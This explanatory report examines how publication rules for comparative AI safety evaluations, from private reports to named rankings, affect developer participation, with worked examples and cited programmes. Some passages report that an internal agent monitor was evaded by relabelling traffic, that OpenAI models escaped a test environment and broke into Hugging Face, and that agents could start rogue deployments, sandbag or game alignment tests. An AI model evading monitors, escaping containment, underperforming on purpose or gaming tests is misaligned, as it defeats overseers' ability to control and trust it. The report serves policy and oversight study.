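# Confidential or named results: how publication rules affect whether AI developers join comparative safety tests

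## What developers submit to, and what an evaluator can keep confidential

A comparative safety evaluation applies the same procedure to several developers' AI models or safety practices so that people can compare the results. The developers are the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits, industry consortia and university groups. Some publish a score beside each company's name. Others promise not to rank the companies publicly, or they remove the names from the results, hoping that more companies will cooperate. Opponents argue that these promises mainly help the companies with the weakest safety.

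In a simple case, an evaluator writes 500 requests that no model should fulfil, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, a phishing email aimed at pensioners, or a plan for following someone home. It sends them to five models and counts how many each one answers. If one model answers 10 and another answers 190, the second has much weaker protection against such requests. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, would class this as a safeguard evaluation, because the model's protections are switched on. It is also a benchmark, because standard scoring lets anyone compare models and repeat the test. Other evaluations are run with the protections off, to find out the worst a model could do, or by experts who attack the model however they like (red-teaming). Red-teaming results are harder to compare, because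 they depend partly on how good the attackers are.

### Which tests need the developer's consent

An evaluator can send those 500 requests to products already on sale without special permission. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks this as the lowest level of access. The company's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, usage limits can make the sample too small, and any danger the evaluator finds has already reached customers. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

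An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, and may get a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and the right to train the model further. White-box access gives the evaluator a full view of the model. Deeper access makes tests more accurate but also exposes the developer more, since a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design from the next-word probabilities alone. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5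 had about a week.

The developer also controls access to its records and staff. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor might want sources such as incident reports, board minutes, logs of computing use and interviews with employees. These can establish whether a company followed its own release procedure, which test requests cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

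Participation, then, means active cooperation, so a company does not participate when someone merely tests its public chatbot. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute regularly tests public models and also works with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their most advanced ones. The right to publish also tends to depend on whether the model is public. Under the terms in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators can publish freely when they test a released model, while work on an unreleased one falls under a non-disclosure agreement and needs the company's approval. A promise of confidentiality can therefore help an evaluator get only what a developer is able to refuse, and the test of 500 requests on public products requires nothing of that kind.

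### What a confidentiality rule can cover

"Confidential" can refer to at least six things, and an evaluator can keep any of them back while publishing others.

An evaluator can keep a developer's participation confidential. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have left silently before approving the release of its non-public information. Under such a term, a list of participants includes only the companies that stayed. Evaluators can also keep names confidential, sometimes even internally. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the institute gives separate code names to each main company and each pre-release test.

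An evaluator can also describe what it found at each company without comparing the companies. METR acknowledges "efforts not to invite salient comparisons" in its pilot. Evidence can be withheld even when the company is named. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) names the company and makes the main conclusions public, but most of the best evidence is redacted. Finally, an evaluator can delay publication. METR sent the pilot's participants a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. A longer delay could give a company time to repair a fault before the public hears of it.

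### Six publication rules, from most to least private

Suppose the five models in the example belong to five invented developers. Out of 500 harmful requests, Alder's model answers 10 (2%), Birch's 20 (4%), Cedar's 25 (5%), Dogwood's 55 (11%) and Elm's 190 (38%). Elm is the laggard, a developer whose safety results are much worse than its peers'. How much an outsider learns about Elm depends on the publication rule.

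| Publication rule | What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Nothing. Elm alone reads that it answered 38%, and perhaps that it came last of five | Nothing about any developer |
| Aggregate results | "Five models answered 12% of requests on average" | The group has a problem, but not that one model gave 190 of the 300 harmful answers |
| De-identified results | Model P 5%, Q 38%, R 2%, S 11%, T 4% | One model is far worse than the rest, but not whose it is |
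| Named grades in broad bands | Good (under 10%): Alder, Birch, Cedar. Fair (10–25%): Dogwood. Poor (over 25%): Elm | Elm did badly. Alder and Cedar look the same |
| Named scores | All five names with all five percentages | Elm answered more than three times as many as Dogwood |
| Full ranking | 1 Alder, 2 Birch, 3 Cedar, 4 Dogwood, 5 Elm | Elm came last. Without the scores, nobody can tell by how much |

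A bare ranking contains less information than named scores, but it sits at the bottom of the table because a headline writer can copy "Elm comes last" straight from the page. Anyone can sort five numbers, though, so a no-ranking promise that allowed named scores would be close to worthless. Here the term means a promise to publish neither a ranking of the participants nor results from which a reader could easily make one. Private reports, aggregate results and de-identified results are compatible with it, at least on paper. Broad bands are a doubtful case. They keep the promise to Alder, Birch and Cedar, but Elm is alone in the bottom band, so readers can see that it came last.

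Real programmes use rules from both ends of the table. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, complains that the White House's voluntary testing framework publishes no results and leaves outsiders unsure even of what it tests. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, removed the names from its results for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. At the public end, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on a scale from A+ to F and ranks them all. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Mistral came last.

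Fine rankings can be statistically unreliable. Birch and Cedar differ by five answers in 500, and a different batch of similar requests might well reverse their order. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, gives a similar example. A model that scores 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. This uncertainty is a reason to publish error ranges or group scores into bands. It does not explain the gap between Elm's 38% and Dogwood's 11%, which is far larger than any plausible error.

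### Working out who is who

Removing names gives little protection in a test of five developers, though it works well in a survey of ten thousand people. Five names can be matched to five scores in 120 ways, but each developer knows its own score, so it has only 24 to consider. If two developers share their scores with each other, they have only 6.

An outsider can do even better if the models are on sale, by writing a few hundred similar requests, sending them to all five products and looking for the one that answers about 38% of them. The requests don't have to match the test's exactly, because Elm's score is so far from the others. Birch and Cedar would be much harder to tell apart. So de-identification works best for developers with middling scores, who have the least to hide, and least well for the developer with the worst score.

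Outsiders can identify a developer in two other ways that take less effort, or none. If Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each announce their own result, the remaining score is Elm's. If the evaluator prints sample answers, their style may reveal which model wrote them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deployed, and an outsider could try a similar technique to match anonymous answers to public products.

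Published averages can also reveal individual scores. Suppose the evaluator reports an average of 12% for five models one year. Elm then drops out, the other four scores stay the same, and the next average is 5.5%. The five scores added up to 60 (5 × 12) and the remaining four add up to 22 (4 × 5.5), so Elm scored 38%. With only two participants, each can work out the other's score immediately by subtracting its own from the total.

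Rounding the results would make it harder to match de-identified results to developers. Adding participants would too, but few companies are at the frontier (METR's pilot had four). Matching is also harder when the test covers unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query, though this protection may last only until release.

### Rankings, trade secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic's October 2026 announcement gives two familiar reasons developers have for keeping parts of an evaluation confidential: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also cited trade secrets when they sought control over what evaluators may publish.

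Neither reason is a strong argument against ranking developers. Knowing that Elm's model answered 190 of 500 requests would not help a competitor work out how Elm trained it or help a criminal make a nerve agent. ISED Canada says evaluators should consider withholding hazardous question sets, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test sets that might end up in training data. Its list does not include developers' names or scores. The department recommends openness by default, with fuller detail for the developer itself and for trusted bodies such as governments. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the complete audit report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. An evaluator could follow either scheme in full and still publish a ranking of named developers.

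The separation is not perfect. Rivals might learn commercially valuable information from an unreleased model's capability score, such as how far ahead its developer is. Naming the model with the weakest safeguards also helps would-be abusers find it, although they can discover this about public products by trying them. Both concerns weaken once the model is on sale or the developer has fixed the fault, so they are better reasons to delay publication than to withhold results permanently.

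Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them, and the score then means little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable arrangement has to protect the privacy of both sides. Google DeepMind (2026) has since announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which outside evaluators' questions stay inside a cryptographic "box" and can't be used for later training. Hiding the questions this way is compatible with every rule in the table.

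### Two effects of a publication rule

A publication rule can change who submits to testing (its participation effect) and how safe the participants later become (its improvement effect). Measuring either effect requires a comparison with what would have happened under another rule, so a participation rate alone is not enough.

If Elm refuses to take part under named scores but agrees once the evaluator promises to remove the names, the participation effect of that promise is the addition of Elm. If all five developers would have taken part under either rule, the effect is zero, even though participation is 100%. The United States may soon have high participation that is similarly unrelated to such a promise. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies have agreed to engage outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.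 If they all do, nearly all the leading American developers will take part in some form of outside review, but they will do so because of a White House accord, so the participation rate will not show what a no-ranking promise achieves.

A participation rate also counts every developer equally. If four out of five developers take part and Elm is the one missing, the test loses the model responsible for nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers, and the published average falls from 12% to 5.5% even though no model has become safer. This distortion, called selection, arises when developers who take part differ systematically from those who don't. Brundage and colleagues also worry that under partial participation, responsible developers bear the cost of auditing while the public remains exposed to the least responsible ones.

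The improvement effect is harder to measure. If Elm's model answers 15% of the requests a year later, Elm may have acted on the result, or safeguards may have improved across the industry. Private reports add to the difficulty because a company's response, whether a repair or a decision to do nothing, may never become public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses publicly available evidence of how companies responded to evaluations, so it could miss such cases.

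The two effects can also conflict. A private report might persuade Elm to take part but leave its score at 38%. Publishing named scores might give Dogwood a reason to lower its 11%, but might also lead Elm to refuse any test it can.

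## The case for confidentiality: developers will show more if they are not ranked

Supporters of a no-ranking promise argue that developers can refuse to cooperate, and that the prospect of coming last in public gives them a reason to. Evaluators most need to see the things developers can withhold, mainly unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator who gives up the ranking therefore gets evidence that no outsider could otherwise obtain, and can use it to press the developer for repairs or to warn a government.

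The organisations discussed below each make only parts of this argument, and some of their reasons for secrecy have little to do with rankings.

### The freedom to refuse

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first round of assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but added that the access fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Developers often refuse partially in this way, by letting the evaluator in but showing less. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who grant access can still substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

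Developers also have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on the publication rule. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes hold national-security information that AI companies lack. A company that wants to know whether its model would help a weapons programme may therefore need an institute's help. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute even though they objected that its tests differ from those of its American counterpart.

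The case for confidentiality assumes that developers are free to refuse testing, which is false wherever refusing would lose them something they can't do without, such as permission to operate. The law is already limiting that freedom. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois statute that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

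### The cost of coming last

Charnock and colleagues also describe how publication could hurt a developer. Assessors might find, for instance, that a monitoring system the company had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity by AI agents. As long as assessment is voluntary, publishing such findings puts developers that give assessors access at a disadvantage to those that don't. Charnock and colleagues expect a "chilling effect" on how many developers take part and how much access they allow.

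Rankings make this worse because somebody always comes last, however good the field is, so even a fairly safe developer may prefer to stay out. Suppose Elm, whose model answers 38% of harmful requests, stays away while the other four developers join. Dogwood then comes last with 11%. If Dogwood expects this and stays away too, Cedar comes last with 5%. Broad named grades avoid this problem, since Cedar would still be graded "Good" without Dogwood and Elm. The argument is therefore stronger against rankings than against naming companies at all.

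An evaluator that promises confidentiality cannot stop others from ranking the same companies. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its summer 2026 index. It also put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's "diverse engagement with external testing", so a public ranking can also reward a developer for allowing outside tests. The premise that developers show more when they are not ranked would look false if companies near the bottom of such rankings lost no customers, staff or investors and kept cooperating with the organizations that ranked them.

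### Evidence from inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer sees it if it is stolen or the developer's staff misuse it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, therefore urges companies to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely in-house. Outsiders can't run those tests unless the developer gives them the model.

Some faults also cannot be seen from outside the company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anyone could relabel an agent's traffic by changing one setting, and the monitor would then miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure,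 and testers could not have found it by querying the public chatbot.

Incident investigations need similar access. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need, including staff interviews, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

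But METR named Anthropic when it published the monitoring flaw, so getting inside did not require anonymity in that case. Anthropic might have been less willing if METR had set the flaw beside a rival's better result. The premise would be wrong if assessments from inside seldom changed the conclusions people had already drawn from public products.

### What the promise buys

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a long-running example of the trade. Ilott and Leung wrote that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year and could not release all its results, "since they often contain sensitive material". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the institute's close relationships with developers for helping to fix vulnerabilities before the systems were widely used. If that is right, the public benefited from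 unpublished findings. But the government is describing its own institute, and its claim doesn't show that publishing more would have driven the developers away.

Sometimes a safety question can be answered without naming developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of judging whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR planned to assess each company and publish the combined results. Its pilot with four companies in early 2026 gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without any human knowing. A government can use that conclusion to decide whether to worry about the industry, but it would need a ranking to decide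 which company to inspect first.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company shares with outside testers and what it requires in return. OpenAI has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether it is deliberately underperforming. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract treats the outputs of an unreleased model, and any work the tester produces by using it, as confidential. Under a separate excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the public version.

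OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for these terms and does not mention rankings. A right to approve publications would still let it block a ranking that drew on an unreleased model. The terms have not prevented all publication, since OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review.

The usual objection is that developers with good results would join anyway. Alder, at 2%, would probably welcome a public ranking, and a promise of confidentiality that attracted only developers like Alder would not increase participation.

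Charnock and colleagues compare four options for what to publish after a review: nothing, only an announcement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They think the first two may make developers more willing to take part and the last may make them less willing. They don't treat these predictions as decisive, since they still recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The best test would be to compare what developers do before and after an evaluator switches from unnamed to ranked results. If the same developers stayed and showed it just as much, the promise of confidentiality had not been increasing participation or disclosure.

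### Fear of finding out

A developer that must publish unfavourable results may prefer not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this problem for products in general. They accept that consumers are better off if firms reveal what they already know. But firms investigate more when they can withhold unfavourable results, and this extra knowledge could make voluntary disclosure the better rule overall.

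Suppose, with invented figures, that Dogwood thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. Looking for the flaw costs $1 million, and finding and repairing it early would save $8 million. If the result stays private, looking is worth $1.4 million on average (30% of 8, minus 1). If Dogwood has to publish whatever it finds, and news of a flaw would cost it $6 million, the gain from finding one falls to $2 million. Looking then loses $0.4 million on average (30% of 2, minus 1), so Dogwood is better off not looking.

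This conclusion depends on the numbers and on liability law. If publishing a clean result were worth $1 million to Dogwood, the 70% chance of one would add an expected $0.7 million, and testing would be profitable again. In a 2006 working paper, Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect where firms face no liability and where they pay only for harm caused by negligence. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it took care, the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome.

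For comparative tests, the argument applies only when the developer looks for flaws itself or decides whether an outsider may look. An evaluator who sends requests to a public product will find the flaw whatever Dogwood prefers. In the example, Dogwood is also deterred by the prospect of a flaw being published under its name, which a promise not to rank doesn't necessarily prevent. The argument therefore supports keeping reports private, not just omitting rankings. It would be wrong if developers' own safety testing held steady or grew after a duty to publish took effect.

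### Candour about failures

Confidentiality may also make developers more willing to disclose faults they have already found. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may hold back stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards, though it considers most risks of disclosure minimal or manageable. Charnock and colleagues say that employees may tell an on-site assessor about concerns they have never raised with management, but may also censor themselves. Confidential registries of surgical results are based on much the same hope that people will report failures more honestly when the report won't embarrass them.

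A promise not to rank developers can't guarantee that their test results will stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues mention a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that a court would also order the release of an evaluator's report.

Keeping failures private also stops other developers from learning from them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public information. Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. That would rule out a purely private report, but an evaluator could still explain how a safeguard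 failed without ranking the company that built it. If developers told evaluators who publish named findings about as many failures as they told those who don't, candour would be a poor reason for confidentiality.

### Tests too immature to rank anyone

Cotra also makes one of the better arguments for caution about rankings, though not intentionally. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The UK institute took a similar view of its tests in 2024. Ilott and Leung wrote that "there is no one test which is the test" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science.

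Testers can remove some of the noise by sending more requests, which software can do cheaply. With about 3,300 requests to each model instead of 500, the one-point gap between Birch and Cedar would fall just outside the usual 95% margin of error.

A bigger sample doesn't help when two reasonable tests measure different things. Suppose a second test shows that Alder answers 2% of plain requests and 30% of those disguised as fiction, while Birch answers 4% and 10%. Alder does better if all the requests are plain, but Birch does better if half are disguised, answering 7% overall to Alder's 16%. Neither ranking is wrong, but a published ranking would hide the choice of requests that produced it.

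This argument is a good reason not to rank Alder above Birch, but it doesn't justify hiding Elm's results, since Elm would probably do badly on either test. It also counts against private reports, because a test too crude for the public may also mislead a government or the developer. If several evaluators using different methods kept finding the same companies at the bottom, the argument would not apply to those companies.

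Rankings may also make the tests worse by giving developers a reason to train for the score. Partly to guard against this, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. But keeping the questions secret deals with the crudest form of such training, even when scores are published by name. Developers may also be tempted to train for tests that don't rank them. Cotra finds it hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the alignment tests they report themselves.

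### Keeping rivals' secrets

Trade secrets are a bigger concern when developers give assessors access than when scores are published. An assessor in a developer's office may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with the review, and may later work for a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a safety warning can reveal something useful to a rival. In the model, a confidential channel reduces the rival's reaction.

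An evaluator that works with several competitors has to convince each of them that it won't leak their information. METR's general confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to information that only a few staff may see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. METR also warns staff about model names in calendar entries and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which ones it can access.

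Yet METR's policy expressly lets staff say that METR found one lab's model better than another's on general autonomy tasks, and it contains no general promise not to compare developers. Staff must base their comments about companies on public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close" to some ability. Within those limits, the developers that give METR access to unreleased models evidently tolerate being compared in this way. It is therefore too strong to say that developers need protection from every named comparison, at least for capabilities, where a high score may be flattering, though a low safety score would be harder for them to tolerate.

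## The case for named results: confidentiality protects the least safe developers

A promise not to rank developers most benefits the one with the worst results. In the example of five invented developers, Alder's model answers 2% of harmful requests and Elm's answers 38%. If the evaluator leaves out the names, Alder loses a selling point, while Elm avoids embarrassment and can still truthfully tell customers that it takes part in independent safety testing.

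Three published arguments count against secrecy, but not all of them support a ranking. The Future of Life Institute explains why it grades companies, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, explains why it ranks models' safeguards. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish their evidence.

### Sharing a reputation

If the evaluator publishes only the average of 12%, customers have no reason to treat the five developers differently. Elm looks 26 points better than it is, and Alder looks 10 points worse.

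Publishing only an average also weakens each developer's reason to improve. Suppose Dogwood spends heavily on safeguards and cuts its rate from 11% to 1%. The average falls by only 2 points, and the other four developers share the credit without spending anything. Under named scores, Dogwood would get credit for all 10 points and overtake Alder. De-identified results, unlike an average, show that one model is far worse than the rest, but customers who can't tell which one may distrust all five.

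The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to give companies a reason to improve safety when competition may reward profits instead. By making their practices visible and comparable, the Institute hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" and help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed changes that would raise each company's next grade. The Institute's publicity also encourages rivalry, as in Hardin's (2025) *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*.

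Different groups could act on a named result but not on an average. Customers could choose another supplier, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index meant partly to help them do so. In the trade press, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly treats the Institute's grades as raising questions about how businesses oversee their AI vendors. Investors could ask Elm's board about the risk of lawsuits, engineers could turn down its job offers, and legislators could summon its chief executive.

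### Leaving and redacting

A developer that can withdraw, or remove material from a report, has most reason to do so when its results are bad. In its pilot with four companies, METR let participants leave silently and redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. It noted redactions in the report only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

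This does not show that any company hid a bad result. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR says that, except where noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. But readers cannot check that claim themselves.

Redaction can mislead readers even if every published number is true. Suppose, as before, that Alder's model answers 2% of plain requests and 30% of those disguised as fiction, while Birch's answers 4% and 10%. If each developer may remove one result, both will remove the higher figure. Readers then see 2% for Alder and 4% for Birch, although Alder's model answers more than twice as many requests as Birch's when half of them are disguised.

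Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes letting companies redact dangerous information but having outside experts review the redactions. The experts would be publicly named and have no conflicts of interest, and they would say publicly whether the redactions removed key evidence about risk.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In her September 2026 essay, Cotra says she thinks companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more evidence. Publishing that evidence would let other scientists draw their own conclusions without relying on the investigators' judgement.

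Competitors could learn from the evidence. They already depend on public papers and risk reports for most of what they know about each other's safety work, but Cotra says these are seldom detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. A company needs enough detail to reproduce a method on its own systems and test whether it works there. In theory, companies could exchange these details privately, but she writes that "that's been tried and it's very difficult in practice". Her brief remark counts against the idea that private reports would be enough because companies would share the lessons among themselves.

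Publication would also let outside scientists join in. They have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone, but less to gain from speed than company employees, so Cotra expects them to favour different trade-offs. She had already described the drawback of excluding them in July, in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), which looked back on METR's pilot. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report, because the companies had not finished their redactions. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many points it had not considered.

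Her third reason is that readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well or whether the company picked a friendly one. The evaluators' independence is already in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Published evidence would let critics check the evaluators' work. The Future of Life Institute's index only partly allows this, because the institute names its seven reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential.

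Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. Companies will redact some of their intellectual property, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

Cotra's argument depends only partly on naming developers. A competitor can copy a good monitoring method without knowing who invented it, but a reader who wants to check an evaluator's work by repeating a test has to know which model to use. Detailed evidence about a company's systems would also tend to reveal which company it is. The argument is therefore a strong case against private reports and bare averages and a moderate case against removing names, but it gives no reason to rank developers.

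### When the weakest model sets the risk

FAR.AI's argument does depend on comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach. FAR.AI attacked four models in the same way and found that the cost of reliably breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Developers had usually compared a new model only with their own previous one. That comparison can show that Elm has improved, but not that it is still the easiest model to break.

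An attacker who picks one of the five invented models at random gets an answer to 12% of harmful requests on average. One who tries all five gets an answer to at least 38%, because Elm alone answers that many, and to about 51% if the models' failures are unrelated. Cutting Elm's rate to 5% would lower the 51% to about 24%, while making Alder perfect would lower it only to 50%. An evaluator concerned about attackers who try every model should therefore care far more about Elm than about the average.

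The argument holds only if attackers can easily switch models. They need access to Elm's model, and it has to be capable enough to give useful answers. A weak model that agrees to help design a pathogen may be less dangerous than a strong one that agrees only rarely. Trying several models also takes time and may attract attention, and FAR.AI says the attacker may give up or get caught before finding one that will help.

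An average matters more when people don't choose a model for its weaknesses. Suppose the five percentages showed how often each model gives dangerous medical advice, and that Alder had 60% of users, Birch 20%, Cedar 10%, Dogwood 8% and Elm 2%. Users would get such advice about 4.1% of the time on average. Halving Alder's rate, from 2% to 1%, would lower that figure by 0.6 points, while halving Elm's, from 38% to 19%, would lower it by less than 0.4. For harms like this, the most popular model can matter more than the worst one. With loss of control, however, a single developer's failure could be enough to cause a disaster, even without an attacker looking for it.

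The least safe model may be one that an evaluator can test without the developer's permission. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. In that case, the evaluator would gain nothing by promising the developer confidentiality. But naming the model may not achieve much either, because attackers can keep using their copies after the developer releases a safer version.

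FAR.AI left operational details out of the public version of its ranking to make it less useful to attackers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they gave frontier companies an unredacted report before publication so the companies could correct errors and strengthen their safeguards.

### What a score leaves out

Public scores can push developers towards whatever the evaluator measures. If Elm's model refused every request, including harmless ones, it would score a perfect 0% in the example and be useless. Artificial Analysis avoids this by combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones. But the first version of its index leaves out harms that are a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or that depend heavily on context, such as breaches of privacy. A developer could therefore rise in the ranking while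 its model got worse in all of these areas.

The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index had a different weakness, in that a company could earn credit on one indicator by answering the Institute's own survey, without making any model safer. But this also gave companies a reason to cooperate with an evaluator that was going to rank them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time that winter. Answering a survey is much less demanding than giving access to an unreleased model, but the response shows that developers don't always avoid evaluators who rank them.

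### Naming without ranking

Much of the case for named results doesn't depend on ranking developers. Customers who want to avoid Elm don't need to know whether Birch is better than Cedar. An evaluator could set a limit of 10% and report that Alder, Birch and Cedar passed while Dogwood and Elm failed. All five could pass the following year.

FAR.AI publishes something similar alongside its leaderboard, a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that tests whether a model can withstand a set of common attacks that other developers already have working defences against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems and concentrate their limited testing budgets on the models that most need scrutiny. A company that fails cannot easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet, because its competitors already use the methods it needs.

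A pass mark hides some differences. Elm and Dogwood both fail despite the wide gap between them, and Cedar gets no credit for falling from 5% to 1%. Timm and colleagues stress that passing doesn't guarantee a model is secure. Publishing scores keeps pressure on developers that have already passed, but the case for named results depends mainly on identifying the ones that fail.

### Whether anyone acts

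Reputational pressure works only if a bad result costs the developer more than fixing the problem. Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year from its customers, and better safeguards would cost $5 million. If a bad score drives away 1% of that business, the developer loses $2 million a year and may decide to accept the loss. If the score drives away 4%, the developer loses $8 million a year, and the safeguards would pay for themselves within a year.

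Customers may be slow to leave because many of the harms fall on other people. A retailer that uses Elm's model to answer questions about deliveries loses nothing directly when the same model helps a stranger make a bomb. Some users may even prefer a model that refuses less. For these dangers, pressure has to come mainly from people with other reasons to care, such as legislators, government buyers, or investors worried about liability.

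The record of naming developers is mixed so far. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for some of the worst grades in the Institute's index. By July 2026, Meta's overall grade had risen slightly, while DeepSeek's and xAI's had fallen to an F. The publicity may have helped at Meta, but it evidently wasn't enough at the other two. Meta's rise is also weak evidence that publicity works, because the Institute had changed some of its reviewers and indicators in the meantime.

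Companies with better grades have also resisted the pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some had made their commitments depend on what competitors did. The companies might have retreated further without the grades, but their fear of falling behind mattered more than the grades.

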